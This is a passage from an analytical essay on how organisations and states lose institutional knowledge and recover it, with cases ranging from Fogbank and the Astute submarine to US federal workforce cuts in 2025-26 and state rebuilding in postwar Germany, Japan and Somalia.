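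The next premise is that new designers learn this judgment by working beside experienced ones for years. If so, it will disappear when a generation of designers retires without successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a ban on nuclear tests could weaken this judgment even without disarmament, because new designers would never find out whether their predictions were right. Better computers and non-nuclear experiments can replace some of this practice, but it is hard to be sure how much without a nuclear test.

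Finally, they argue that rebuilding the weapons would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them. Their evidence comes from countries that built the bomb after the United States. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 and tested a bomb a little over two years later. The Soviet Union needed about four years from the start of its full-scale effort in 1945, although its spies had supplied a detailed description of the American design. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

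These delays are weaker evidence of missing tacit knowledge than they appear, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium while recovering from a war. Later reinventors would also have advantages over the people who built the first bomb. They would know it was possible, and might have surviving weapons, better computers and stocks of plutonium.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that their conclusion is qualified. They claim that the existing ability to design nuclear weapons could lapse and take time to regain, not that nobody could ever build the weapons again. This weaker claim is probably right about advanced warheads but probably wrong about crude ones. As with the food inspectorate, the difficulty of recovery depends on exactly what one wants to restore.

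### Fogbank

A few years after their article, the United States found that it had lost part of its ability to make one of its existing nuclear weapons, the W76 warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The W76 contains a material codenamed Fogbank, whose composition the government keeps secret. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until about 1989 and later closed the production line.

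When the government decided to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank. In March 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of how Y-12 made the material, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The agency, which runs the weapons plants, had recognised the danger years in advance. It planned to build a new facility early and to practise in a small pilot plant during construction, but GAO found that the agency did not carry out this plan effectively.

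Los Alamos, which had designed the warhead, described the technical problem in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* the same year. Engineers built the new facility to be equivalent to the old one, but its output did not meet the quality requirements. When they checked the historical records, some were vague. Some of the new equipment was equivalent but not identical to the old, and differences that had looked trivial on paper turned out to matter.

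Even after they had dealt with these differences, the material was still not right. They eventually traced the remaining fault to one of the ingredients. The modern purification process removed an impurity that Fogbank needed. The original workers had not known this. Their less pure ingredient had given good results, so they had no reason to write anything down about it.

Better record-keeping would therefore not have been enough. The dam engineer could have mentioned the faulty gauge if someone had asked her, but even a perfect interview with the retired Fogbank workers would not have revealed the impurity. Their method depended partly on the supplies and equipment they used, and it worked only as long as those stayed the same.

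Fogbank production had stopped for almost twenty years. According to GAO, the Fogbank problem cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year. The people who solved it were mostly scientists and engineers at Y-12 and Los Alamos, and most had never done the original work. Using old records and chemical analysis, they fully recovered the ability to make the material and came to understand it better than the people who had first made it.

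### The Astute submarine

Britain's difficulty was larger because it had let a whole design workforce shrink. The yard at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, began building the Vanguard class of missile submarines in 1986, but the government did not sign the contract for the next class, the Astute attack submarines, until 1997. In those eleven years the yard lost a large part of its workforce, including many experienced designers. It was still finishing the last Vanguards, but that work gave nobody practice in designing a new submarine.

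Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied the programme for the Ministry of Defence and found that the ministry had lost expertise too (Schank and colleagues, *Learning from Experience, Volume III*, 2011). The ministry had once led submarine design, but for Astute it gave most of the responsibility to the contractor and cut its own technical staff. That left it with too few people who could tell that the design was going badly at a contractor that was itself short of people able to do the work. The yard was also adopting three-dimensional computer design, which its designers had never used on a submarine.

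By 2002 the programme was clearly in serious trouble. The ministry and the contractor, by then BAE Systems, renegotiated the contract in 2003. The ministry added about £430 million, and BAE accepted losses of about £250 million. They also brought in Electric Boat, the Connecticut company that designs and builds submarines for the US Navy. Electric Boat had recent experience with the same sort of design software, and it supplied designers and managers, one of whom took charge of the project at Barrow.

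HMS Astute entered service in 2010 instead of 2005. By 2009 the first three boats were 57 months late and about £1.35 billion, or 53%, over their original budget. The loss of skills was only part of the cause. The first price was unrealistic, and the new software would have created problems even for an experienced team. But those problems were harder to solve because so few people on either side of the contract had designed a submarine before.

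### What the relearners had to work with

In both cases, the people doing the work could test the results. Existing warheads still contained the old Fogbank, and the material had a specification, so the engineers could tell a bad batch from a good one. Submarines had to pass trials. Without such a test, the Fogbank engineers could have made inferior material for years and believed they had recovered the process. Many public services have no equivalent test. If new inspectors approve a dangerous dam, the mistake may not come to light until the dam fails.

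Someone also has to notice the failure and care about it. The Navy was waiting for warheads and the Ministry of Defence for submarines, and both had the money to keep trying after the first attempts failed. The ministry still took about five years to act, because it had cut the staff who would have seen the trouble sooner. Lost knowledge is therefore less likely to be regained when customers can no longer judge the work, or when they have no alternative supplier and no power to complain, like most people who depend on a public office.

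The Barrow shipyard still had people who knew how to build submarines, and it needed help mainly with design. Almost nobody who had made the warhead material Fogbank remained, but chemists could work out through experiments what the original staff had never known. This took longer than it would have with the original staff, and it was possible only because there was a physical object to analyse. When a ministry loses its knowledge of how to settle disputes between its departments, there is no such object to analyse.

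Barrow's recovery relied most on outsiders, as did the recovery of the inspectorate that was short of trainers. Electric Boat could help only because the United States had kept designing submarines while Britain had not.

Both cases probably make recovery look easier than it usually is. They concern weapons that rich governments were determined to have, and the work resumed within about twenty years. Investigators wrote about these cases partly because they were expensive and successful. Nobody would write such a report about a capability that a poor country lost and never tried to regain, or about one whose loss nobody noticed.

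## What happens when many officials leave at once

Barrow lost its submarine designers over eleven years, but a government can lose thousands of officials within months by dismissing them, paying them to go or giving them reasons to leave. The damage is hard to measure because agencies already in trouble tend to lose staff. If an office works badly after half its people have gone, the departures may or may not have caused the decline. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where people left for reasons unrelated to their organisation's performance.

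### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jews and political opponents from public employment, including university posts. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) uses both events to compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings and equipment, following science departments at German and Austrian universities until 1980.

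The number of scientists a department lost depended largely on how many Jewish scholars it had employed, and the damage to its building depended on where the bombs fell. Neither had much to do with whether the department had been improving or declining, so the departments that escaped are a fair guide to what would have happened to the others without these losses.

When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered it by 0.05. If output were normally distributed, the first loss would move a median department to about the 42nd percentile and the second to about the 48th. Departments had recovered from the bombing by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less in 1980, almost fifty years after the dismissals.

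Waldinger found that losing star scientists did much more harm than losing others, because stars attract other good scientists. In earlier work on the same dismissals, he had found no sign that the colleagues who stayed became less productive. The long decline therefore probably came through recruitment, as departments that had lost their best scientists hired weaker ones, who then attracted others like them.

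A tax office may have nobody whose departure matters as much as a Nobel laureate's does to a physics department. Science also now depends on much more expensive equipment, so bombed laboratories might take longer to recover. But the mechanism could operate in any office where good recruits want to learn from good seniors. It also helps to explain how an organisation can refill its posts and still not recover.

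### New mayors and school tests in Brazil

In Brazil, a new mayor's party can replace municipal staff far below the top, including school staff. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the ruling party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Such close results are nearly down to luck, so the two groups of towns should have been similar before the election.

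This method would fail if ruling parties could tip close races in their favour, since narrow wins would then outnumber narrow losses. Akhtari and colleagues tested for this and found almost exactly as many towns where the ruling party narrowly won as where it narrowly lost.

The companion paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, reports that after a change of party, the share of new employees in local government was 11 percentage points higher than in towns where the same party stayed in power. The new mayors did most of this hiring within a few months, and the total number of staff grew. Yet test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 47th or 48th. The effect is small, but it is an average across all the town's municipal schools.

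The best evidence that staff turnover was responsible is that scores did not change in schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns. This makes a local recession or general political turmoil an unlikely explanation. A replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

The comparison can't separate the effect of replacing people from the effect of who replaced them, since the new mayor may have chosen the replacements for their loyalty. Some of the harm may also come before the newcomers arrive. *Lame-duck governments disrupt the bureaucracy and service delivery before leaving office*, a post on The Journal of Politics blog, describes research which found that Brazilian governments that have lost an election disrupt public services during their last months. Still, the schools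 taught slightly worse even though the towns had more employees than before, so full staffing is weak evidence that an office has recovered.

### The purge of the Iraqi state

In 2003 the United States and its allies removed a much larger part of a state at once. After invading Iraq, they governed it through the Coalition Provisional Authority, led by the American diplomat Paul Bremer. Its Order Number 1, of 16 May, banned the four senior ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment. It also removed every full party member from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities and hospitals. Order Number 2, a week later, dissolved the army, the defence and information ministries and the intelligence services.

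Nobody kept a reliable count of the people who lost their jobs. Estimates for the first order range from about 20,000 to 100,000, and most estimates for the second are several hundred thousand. Many teachers, doctors and engineers had joined the party because their careers required it, but the first order removed people for their party rank, regardless of their conduct or ability.

The Authority began to back down almost at once. By the summer of 2003 it was paying stipends to former soldiers, who had protested, and recruiting a new army. In April 2004 Bremer conceded that officials had carried out the first order badly and promised to let thousands of teachers return. In 2008 the Iraqi parliament replaced the rules with a law that allowed many lower-ranking members to return to work or draw a pension.

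The orders were not the only cause of what went wrong afterwards. Looters had wrecked most of Baghdad's ministry buildings in April, before either order, and more than a decade of sanctions had reduced officials' pay to very little. Most soldiers had also gone home during the invasion, which was Bremer's main defence of the second order. An insurgency and then a civil war followed, and no similar country went through all this without a purge, so the effect of the orders is hard to separate from the rest.

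The orders' direct effects are easier to establish. They made it illegal for ministries to keep many of their senior managers, just when people were needed to find the surviving files and get salaries paid. They also dissolved the army, so the Authority had to build a new one. Although the soldiers had gone home, the army had still had ranks and a list of names, and a government could have tried to call it back. Historians can argue about how much of the later violence the orders caused, but they cannot measure it.

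### A tenth of the American civil service in a year

Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has been reducing its civil service in peacetime, with its departments still in place. His administration froze most hiring, dismissed many recent recruits and offered other employees "deferred resignation", in which they agreed to leave and usually received several months of paid leave first. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative led by Elon Musk, drove many of the early cuts.

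The federal civilian workforce fell 10.3%, from 2,312,301 employees in December 2024 to 2,074,649 a year later, according to *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (DeSilver, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis. About 348,000 people left in 2025, up from 193,000 in 2024, and only 117,000 joined, down from 263,000. Departures rose by about 156,000 and hiring fell by about 147,000, so the drop in hiring accounts for almost half of the difference between the two years.

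Other totals differ because they cover different agencies and dates. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that 22 large agencies lost nearly 256,000 employees, or more than 11%, between December 2024 and January 2026. The count excludes contractors, and two agencies did not supply data. One was the US Agency for International Development, which ran foreign aid and shrank from 4,895 employees to 370, by DeSilver's count. About 65% of the departures GAO counted came in the second half of 2025, when the deferred resignations took effect, so many offices have been working without these people for little more than a year.

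The cuts fell hardest on newcomers. Employees with less than two years' experience dropped from 16.2% of the workforce to 10.3%, or from roughly 375,000 people to 214,000. Part of the drop came from employees passing the two-year mark with few recruits to replace them, but newcomers were also more likely to leave. GAO found that 19% of employees on probation left during 2025, compared with 15% of all employees, according to Federal News Network's *Federal workforce losses had steeper impact on probationary employees* (2026). Losing a trainee has little effect on an office in the first year, but fifteen years later the office may have few candidates to run a department.

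In *Right-Sizing with Purpose* (Kupor, 2025), Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), justified the administration's cuts on the grounds that the government had to put its finances on a more sustainable path and that technology would let smaller teams work better. He has also stressed that few of the departures were involuntary, by his count about 24,000 of an expected 317,000 in 2025 (Bloomberg News, 2025). An analyst quoted by Columbia Gorge News adds that many of the cuts hit work that state governments were already doing, for example in education and housing.

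If the states do the same work as a federal office, the public may lose little when that office closes. Whether officials resign or are dismissed matters much less to an agency's capacity than to the officials themselves, because an experienced official takes the same knowledge with her either way. A general resignation offer also lets employees decide who leaves, and those who can easily find other work have the most reason to accept.

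### The personnel office and its plans for AI

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) manages personnel policy and pensions for the whole federal government. Its headcount fell by 1,052 people, or 35%, between December 2024 and March 2026, according to GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026). OPM had grown by 17% in the previous five years, so part of the decline reversed recent growth, but the agency still ended up 23% smaller than it was in 2019.

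OPM lost people at both ends of their careers. The number of employees aged 60 or over fell by 49%, and 41% of those under 30 left. Of all the people who left, 57% had served for 11 years or more. The office therefore lost many of its potential trainers and trainees in the same fifteen months.

Kupor described two ways of deciding what to cut. OPM stopped some work altogether, such as leadership training for federal employees, because he thought the government could no longer afford it. It kept other work but relied on technology to replace some of the staff. For example, processing federal pensions takes a lot of manual work, and OPM had engineers automating more of it, so he made a smaller cut to that team, based on the savings he expected.

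This approach is risky because OPM cut the staff before it had the savings. GAO found that the retirement office shrank by 16% between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, while OPM reported a historic surge of retirements in 2025, many presumably caused by cuts elsewhere. The office that manages OPM's computer systems shrank by 49%.

For fiscal year 2027, OPM has proposed AI tools and newer computer systems for offices that now have fewer people. One of its examples is exploring whether AI could improve financial reporting, which is still far from having a system that does the work of the people who left. GAO has also found that staff losses at the Internal Revenue Service threaten its ability to benefit from AI, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*. An agency needs people who know the work to choose an AI tool and notice when it is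 wrong.

GAO could not establish how well OPM now works. OPM commented on a draft but supplied none of the documents GAO requested on the reasons for the closures, their expected costs and benefits, and its workforce plans. It also declined to meet and did not answer written questions. OPM's inspector general reported in November 2025 that the losses had created immediate gaps in what the agency could do, and a year later still listed them among OPM's main problems, according to Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds* (2026). *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts* (Heckman, 2026) reports that OPM was inviting more resignations from its healthcare and insurance division in July 2026, so its recovery has probably not begun.

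### Civilians in defence and nuclear weapons

The Defense Department lost far more people but a smaller share of its workforce. Its civilian workforce fell 10.7%, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to GAO figures reported by DefenseScoop (2026). The department had aimed for a cut of 5% to 8%. According to MeriTalk's *GAO: DOD Cut Civilian Workforce Without Consistent Impact Analysis*, the department approved about 53,200 deferred resignations during 2025 and hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years. The hiring freeze thus reduced the workforce at least as much as the resignations did. A freeze leaves posts empty when people happen to leave, regardless of how much those posts matter, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth kept the power to approve exceptions.

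Hegseth said cutting the Pentagon's civilian workforce would make the government more efficient and responsive. Federal law requires him to analyse the effects before he reduces planned civilian staffing, and GAO found that some parts of the department had not consistently done so. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that the department also had no plan to review the effects afterwards. Its officials told GAO of some early benefits, including better organisation, and of strain on the remaining staff, but neither claim comes with a measurement. The department has accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons from the cuts.

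Reinstating fired officials may do little to preserve an agency's workforce. In February 2025 the government fired more than 300 employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had earlier had to rediscover how to make Fogbank, and then reinstated all but a handful, according to Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. Like the loss of the dam engineers who were rehired the next morning, this was the easiest kind to reverse. Even so, the agency shrank from 1,991 federal employees to 1,755 by early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12% Amid Nuclear Modernization Push*. The government had also offered people money to leave, and being fired once may have made the offer more attractive.

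The agency was already short of staff. After a record year of hiring in 2024 it had about 2,000 employees, but an internal study had found that it needed around 700 more. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the agency has since lost more employees than it had recently gained and has cut back its oversight of the security of nuclear material. Reduced oversight is itself a loss of performance, though nobody can yet say whether it has made any material less safe.

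### An institute with 22 people left

The Institute of Education Sciences collects the national statistics on American schools and funds research on what works in them. Between January 2025 and January 2026, its staff fell from 192 to 22. Lieberman (2026), in *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows*, describes GAO's findings on how this happened. In February 2025, Education Department staff had listed 166 employees whose jobs included legally required tasks. When opponents of the layoffs sued, the only document from the time that the government could produce to explain its choice was a one-page organisation chart with the dismissed staff marked in red. The judge called this record "paper-thin" but ruled that she had no authority to reverse the cuts.

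The U.S. Department of Education has argued that the institute's research was too often slow and disconnected from classrooms. Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says* reports GAO's estimate that the cuts saved $33 million in pay and benefits and cost $19 million in severance, paid leave and other expenses. The savings will recur each year the posts stay empty, but most of the costs will not.

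The department soon began rehiring laid-off staff, bringing back seven after paying about $300,000 in severance, and it advertised several posts it had abolished. It told GAO that it lacked people who knew advanced statistical methods and modern data systems. Governing's *Under Court Pressure, Feds Restore Some Education Research Initiatives* reports that the education secretary, Linda McMahon, has said the wider cuts at her department went beyond fat into some of the "muscle". A spokeswoman called the institute's new hiring targeted adjustments during a historic transformation and said it did not show that the restructuring had failed.

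Whether contracts had been restored was harder to judge. By September 2026, the institute had again committed money to 32 of the 108 contracts it had terminated. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Cuts Nearly 90% of Federal Education Research Staff* notes GAO's caution that some of those payments might be legal settlements. A settlement would look much like a restored contract in the accounts but would produce no research.

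The institute's output is a better guide to what has recovered. Congress requires an annual report on the condition of education by 1 June. The 2025 edition came out 11 months late and contained less than usual, but the 2026 edition was on time. The institute's two research centres, however, held no new grant competitions for 17 months. Applications were finally due in October 2026, but as of late September the department had not replaced the contractor that organises the expert reviews. A small staff with a deadline could evidently produce the statistical report again. The effect of the missing grants will take longer to appear, because studies begun in 2025 would not have produced results until some years later.

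### Counting people and counting work

The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights has regained its dismissed staff, at least formally. In March 2025 the department told 299 of the office's employees, about half its staff, that it would lay them off. Keeping them on paid leave while the courts considered the case cost up to $38 million. The department recalled 85 of them in December and cancelled all the layoffs in January 2026. According to Power 107's *Unrealized Education Department cuts cost taxpayers up to $38 million*, officials told GAO that the office had kept up with its work without these people.

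The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights resolved 7,072 complaints between March and September 2025. But it dismissed 90% of them, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department paid laid-off OCR staff $38M while dismissing most complaints*. Settlements in which a school or university agrees to change something fell from 518 in 2024 to 177 in 2025. These usually dip when a new administration takes over, but there were 265 in 2021, the first year under President Biden. Part of the fall may reflect different priorities. Someone who knows the law would have to read a sample of the dismissed complaints to estimate how many deserved an investigation.

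The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, is the case that most favours the administration. Its staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, almost entirely through retirements and resignations. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the changes, points out that the commission then approved construction of a new type of reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. The earlier estimate for such a licence was 36 months. Most of the officials and outsiders GAO asked were not worried about safety or delays.

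This is evidence that an agency can lose a sixth of its staff without slowing down. But the commission had also changed how it reviews applications, and its officials think the new methods could let it do the same work with about 300 fewer posts. It is unclear whether more staff would have made it faster still, and GAO considers it too soon to assess whether the new methods make up for the losses. Speed is also easier to observe than thoroughness, because a flaw that a reviewer missed in a reactor, like one in a dam, may stay hidden for years.

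For much of the rest of the government, outsiders lack even this kind of evidence. The Education Department's inspector general reported that the department had withheld documents and restricted interviews with staff. The department blamed court orders, and its press secretary said it had carried out sweeping reforms with nearly half the staff, according to FedScoop's *Education CIO office lost more than half of its employees*. The inspector general replied that the department had supplied nothing to confirm it was still meeting all its legal duties. DeSilver found that OPM had removed workplace and pay from nearly half of its personnel records for December 2025, so it is hard to tell which local offices have emptied.

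### Posts that take ten years to fill

The government can recruit quickly when it wants to. Immigration and Customs Enforcement grew by 36% in 2025, to 28,272 people, while most other agencies shrank. But recruits need far more time before they can do some jobs than others, and some of the longest delays are in the clean-up of old nuclear weapons sites.

The Energy Department office responsible for nuclear clean-up shrank from 1,272 employees to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, according to GAO. At Hanford, a contaminated former plutonium works in Washington state, federal staff fell from 305 to 209 in one year. These staff oversee contractors who spend nearly $3 billion a year. Cary reports in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* that the site still counts some employees as new after two to five years because the job is so technical, and that a project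 director can need up to ten years to qualify fully for certain projects.

In 2026 Hanford had 175 vacancies and aimed to add 22 people in the fiscal year that ended in September. At that rate it would need about eight years to fill its posts if nobody else left, but 38 of the remaining staff would become eligible to retire by the end of the same year. The vacancies had not stopped any work at the clean-up sites when GAO asked. The department has shifted some tasks to contractors, including contractors that its staff are supposed to oversee. Officials have told GAO that overworked employees could make operations less safe. Even if Hanford had found a trainee for every vacant director's post in 2026, some trainees might not be ready until 2036.

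## Recovery after war and state collapse

Hanford is recruiting inside a state that still pays salaries and enforces contracts. After a lost war or the fall of a government, a country may have to restore those basics too, which has taken anywhere from a few years to several centuries. The scale of the destruction explains little of this difference, and which parts of the administration survived matters more. Germany lost far more people and buildings in the Second World War than Somalia did in its civil war. Yet West Germany had an elected government and working ministries by 1949, while Somalia's government still does not control all its territory 35 years after the old one fell.

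The table compares eight cases using the same questions. For the two ancient cases, archaeologists can date only particular practices, such as writing or the use of coins, so the last column gives those instead.

| Case | Staff | Records | Whom people obeyed | Revenue | Outside help | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1945 | Most stayed or soon returned | Mostly survived in local offices | Occupiers and local officials | Tax offices kept working | Occupation and American aid | About 5 years |
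| Japan, 1945 | Nearly all civil officials stayed | Mostly survived | The existing government | Income tax in trouble until about 1950 | Occupation and American aid | About 5 years |
| Somaliland, 1991 | Few remained | Mostly lost | Clan elders | Port duties, merchants' loans | Very little | About 6 years for a basic government |
| Rest of Somalia, 1991 | Scattered | Mostly lost | Clans, militias, local courts | Armed groups held ports and roads | Large but intermittent | Incomplete after 35 years |
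| Japan, 1477 | Most old governors lost power | Lords made new land surveys | Local lords | Lords' land taxes | Almost none | 113 years |
| China, 1916 | Old officers and gentry stayed | Uneven | Warlords and gentry | Customs duties, provincial taxes | Loans and advisers, then an invasion | 33 years |
| Greece, about 1200 BCE | Palace scribes disappeared | Scribes stopped making them | Probably local chiefs | Palace levies ended | None known | About 400 years for writing |
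| Britain, about 410 | Disappeared within a generation or two | None survive | Local rulers | Land tax ended | None at first | Over 200 years for coinage, nearly 600 for a general tax in coin |

### The officials who came back

In May 1945 Germany had no national government. The Allies divided the country into four zones, but their officers could not run the waterworks or issue ration cards themselves, so they relied on German town halls and district offices, often under a new mayor. These local offices were still open and had most of their files.

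The Allies also wanted to remove Nazis from those offices. By the winter of 1945–46 the Americans had dismissed about 42% of public officials in their zone. Courts in the British zone were so short of judges that the British at first let them appoint one former party member for every judge with a clean record, then dropped that limit in 1946. German tribunals then took over the vetting and classified most of the people they examined as mere "followers" of the regime. In 1951 the West German parliament gave most officials who had lost their posts in 1945 a right to return to public service.

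Many of them reached senior positions. *Die Akte Rosenburg* (2016), Manfred Görtemaker and Christoph Safferling's study of the West German justice ministry, found that 90 of the 170 lawyers who held leading posts there between 1949 and 1973 had belonged to the Nazi party. The American purge had therefore damaged the administration much less than the number of dismissals suggests. The dismissed officials stayed in the country, remembered their work and wanted their jobs back, so the government could rehire them, much as the twelve dam engineers could have been rehired in the first year.

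Much of the harm from this continuity fell on the officials' victims. Regional finance offices had confiscated the property of deported Jews, and after the war the same offices, sometimes the same officials, represented the state when survivors claimed it back. Hans Globke, who had co-written a legal commentary on the Nuremberg race laws, ran Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's office for ten years. In 1968 parliament passed a technical change to the criminal code that made it too late to prosecute many accomplices to Nazi murders. The ministry official in charge of the reform, Eduard Dreher, had been a prosecutor at a Nazi special court. Historians still disagree whether he intended this result.

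Adenauer told parliament in 1952 that he could not build a foreign ministry without some people at the top who knew how the old one had worked. East Germany's experience gives some reason to doubt that West Germany needed to keep so many former officials. The Soviet occupiers dismissed nearly all judges who had been Nazi party members and replaced them with "people's judges", whose first training courses lasted about six months. They also hired tens of thousands of new teachers after similar courses. The courts and schools kept working, which suggests that West Germany could have dismissed many more people and still recovered, though probably more slowly. However, the new judges served a dictatorship that valued loyalty above legal skill, so their record doesn't show how well short courses would have served a democracy.

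Japan kept even more of its administration. The American occupiers governed through the existing cabinet and ministries. They barred about 210,000 people from public life, but roughly four in five were military officers and only about 1,800 were civil servants. Most of these bans had ended by 1952. Nobusuke Kishi, a minister in the wartime cabinet that brought forced labourers from China, spent three years in prison as a suspected war criminal and became prime minister in 1957.

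The Japanese tax system recovered less smoothly than the ministries did. In 1947, when inflation was high and the black market was large, the government began asking people to assess their own income tax. Many under-reported their income, and officials responded by roughly guessing what they owed. In 1949 Japan set up a national tax agency, and an American mission under the economist Carl Shoup recommended lower rates and better bookkeeping. So even with its staff in place, the state needed several years to restore taxpayers' cooperation.

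In both countries, American money and advice reached government offices that could use them. The occupiers of Iraq in 2003 also had money, but they removed senior managers from ministries that looters had already wrecked.

### Why rebuilt cities are weak evidence

The physical recovery of Japan's cities was also fast. Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied it in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002). American bombers had attacked 66 cities and destroyed almost half the buildings in them, but some cities suffered far more than others, and a few, such as Kyoto, escaped almost entirely. Davis and Weinstein asked whether the cities that shrank most during the war grew fastest after it. Their test amounts to estimating b in

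growth from 1947 to 1960 = a + b × growth from 1940 to 1947

If b is 0, a city that lost a third of its people relative to other cities stays that much smaller permanently, while a b of −1 means it makes up the whole loss by 1960. The main estimate was close to −1, which implies nearly full recovery by then. Hiroshima took longer than most cities and returned to its old growth path only around 1975.

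This is good evidence that people return to a ruined place if it still has its harbour, farmland and position on the railway. It fits the finding that German science departments had recovered from the bombing by 1961 but not from the dismissal of their scientists. However, Davis and Weinstein counted residents, and a city can regain its population without regaining its tax inspectors. They also compared cities with each other, so a loss that affected every Japanese city equally would not appear in their results. The cities grew back under a national government that had kept its officials, so the study is not evidence of how fast they would have recovered without one.

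### Somalia and Somaliland

When Siad Barre's government fell in January 1991, Somalia lost its army, police, ministries and central bank. Looters emptied government buildings in the capital, Mogadishu, and rival militias fought over the city. In May the north-west, a former British colony, declared independence as Somaliland. Its starting conditions were no better, because Barre's air force had bombed its main city, Hargeisa, in 1988, and most of the population had fled.

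Somaliland rebuilt a government from institutions outside the old state. Clan elders negotiated local ceasefires and then met in the town of Borama for several months in 1993. They chose a civilian president and made themselves the permanent upper house of parliament. Merchants lent the new government money, and it taxed trade through the port of Berbera. Fighting broke out again in 1994 and lasted until about 1996, but since then Somaliland has had a currency, police, courts and several elections. It has had almost no international recognition and therefore little foreign aid. The political scientist Nicholas Eubank has argued that the shortage of aid helped, because the government had to bargain with the people it wanted to tax.

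The rest of Somalia received much more help. The United States and the United Nations sent troops between 1992 and 1995, and foreign governments later paid for a series of transitional administrations and for African Union soldiers to protect them. A federal government took office in 2012, but its domestic revenue is only about 3% of national income. Al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group fighting it, also collects taxes, including from businesses in Mogadishu.

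Gledhill (2017), in *When State Capacity Dissolves*, offers a partial explanation for why the two regions diverged. He argues that the violence after a state loses its capacity depends on how strong the state and society were before. If both were strong, people can quickly form militias around existing networks, and nothing remains to restrain them. If the state was very weak and had already left security and disputes to tribal or religious leaders, those leaders can go on mediating after it fails. If the state dominated a fragmented society, few groups are able to organise violence once it fails.

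Surviving elders who could mediate were probably necessary for the recovery of Somaliland, which Gledhill mentions as a region that escaped the worst of the war, but they were not enough. Southern Somalia also had clans and elders. Somaliland differed from the south in that one clan family makes up most of its population, its elders had supported the rebel movement against Barre, and it did not contain the national capital, where the winner could expect foreign recognition and aid.

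One national institution, the currency, partly survived in both regions. Somalis kept using the old shilling notes for years after the central bank closed because each trader expected the next to accept them. A practice that people enforce on each other can evidently outlast the office that started it. But using the notes required no knowledge of central banking, so their continued use did not preserve the skills needed to restore the bank.

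### New states in Japan and China

Elders and merchants took over in Somaliland because the old officials had gone. Odell (2014), in *The Rebirth of the State*, argues that the disappearance of an old ruling group can make a new state possible. He compares Japan after 1477 with China after the revolution of 1911.

Japan's central government lost control of the country during the Onin War of 1467–77. It had governed the provinces through 25 to 30 families of military governors, at most 14 of which survived the immediate aftermath. By the mid-1500s about 120 lords ruled independent domains, and only a dozen or so of them came from the old governor families.

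According to Odell, these lords had room to try new methods. Previously, a landholder could owe taxes to several superiors at once. The Imagawa family made its vassals give up their right to tax, collected directly from the villages and then paid the vassals an income. The Hojo family surveyed all the land in its domain and so learned how much tax and how many soldiers each district could supply. Other lords copied these methods, along with written law codes and formal confirmation of property rights. The domains that used them expanded and either absorbed or defeated their two main rivals, leagues of villages and armed Buddhist associations.

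The lords still needed a reason to accept a single ruler. The emperor had no power, but the elite continued to see him as a symbol of a united country. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who began his campaign in 1582, used court titles from the emperor and gave defeated rivals new land to encourage others to surrender sooner. By 1590 he ruled all of Japan. His government was minimal and relied on the lords to run their own domains, but its principles shaped the Tokugawa regime that lasted from 1603 to 1868.

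In China, the old elite kept its power. Most of the warlords who divided the country after about 1916 had been officers under the fallen Qing dynasty, and Odell describes them as mostly conservative men who governed through personal loyalty. Chiang Kai-shek tried to reunite China from 1926, but he also relied on personal ties and on the rural gentry. By 1937, when Japan invaded, he and his allies controlled 12 of 23 provinces. His party had branches in only 18% of the counties he nominally ruled.

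The comparison is suggestive but has several weaknesses. The Imagawa, who pioneered two of the most important reforms, were an old governor family. Odell treats them as an exception because they had not depended on the central government, which implies that independence may matter more than newness. He also notes that Chiang had three more years than Hideyoshi, but Hideyoshi inherited an army and a coalition from Oda Nobunaga, who had begun conquering his neighbours more than twenty years earlier. Chiang also faced a much stronger foreign enemy than any Japanese lord did.

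China's later history supports the argument in part. The Communists, who founded a new state in 1949, broke the power of the gentry by redistributing its land, killing at least hundreds of thousands of people. But at first they kept many ordinary officials from the previous government. Old institutions were useful to a new ruler if they brought in money and did not command an army. The Maritime Customs Service, for example, which the Qing had set up with foreign managers, kept collecting duties through the revolution and the warlord years, and supplied a large part of Chiang's revenue.

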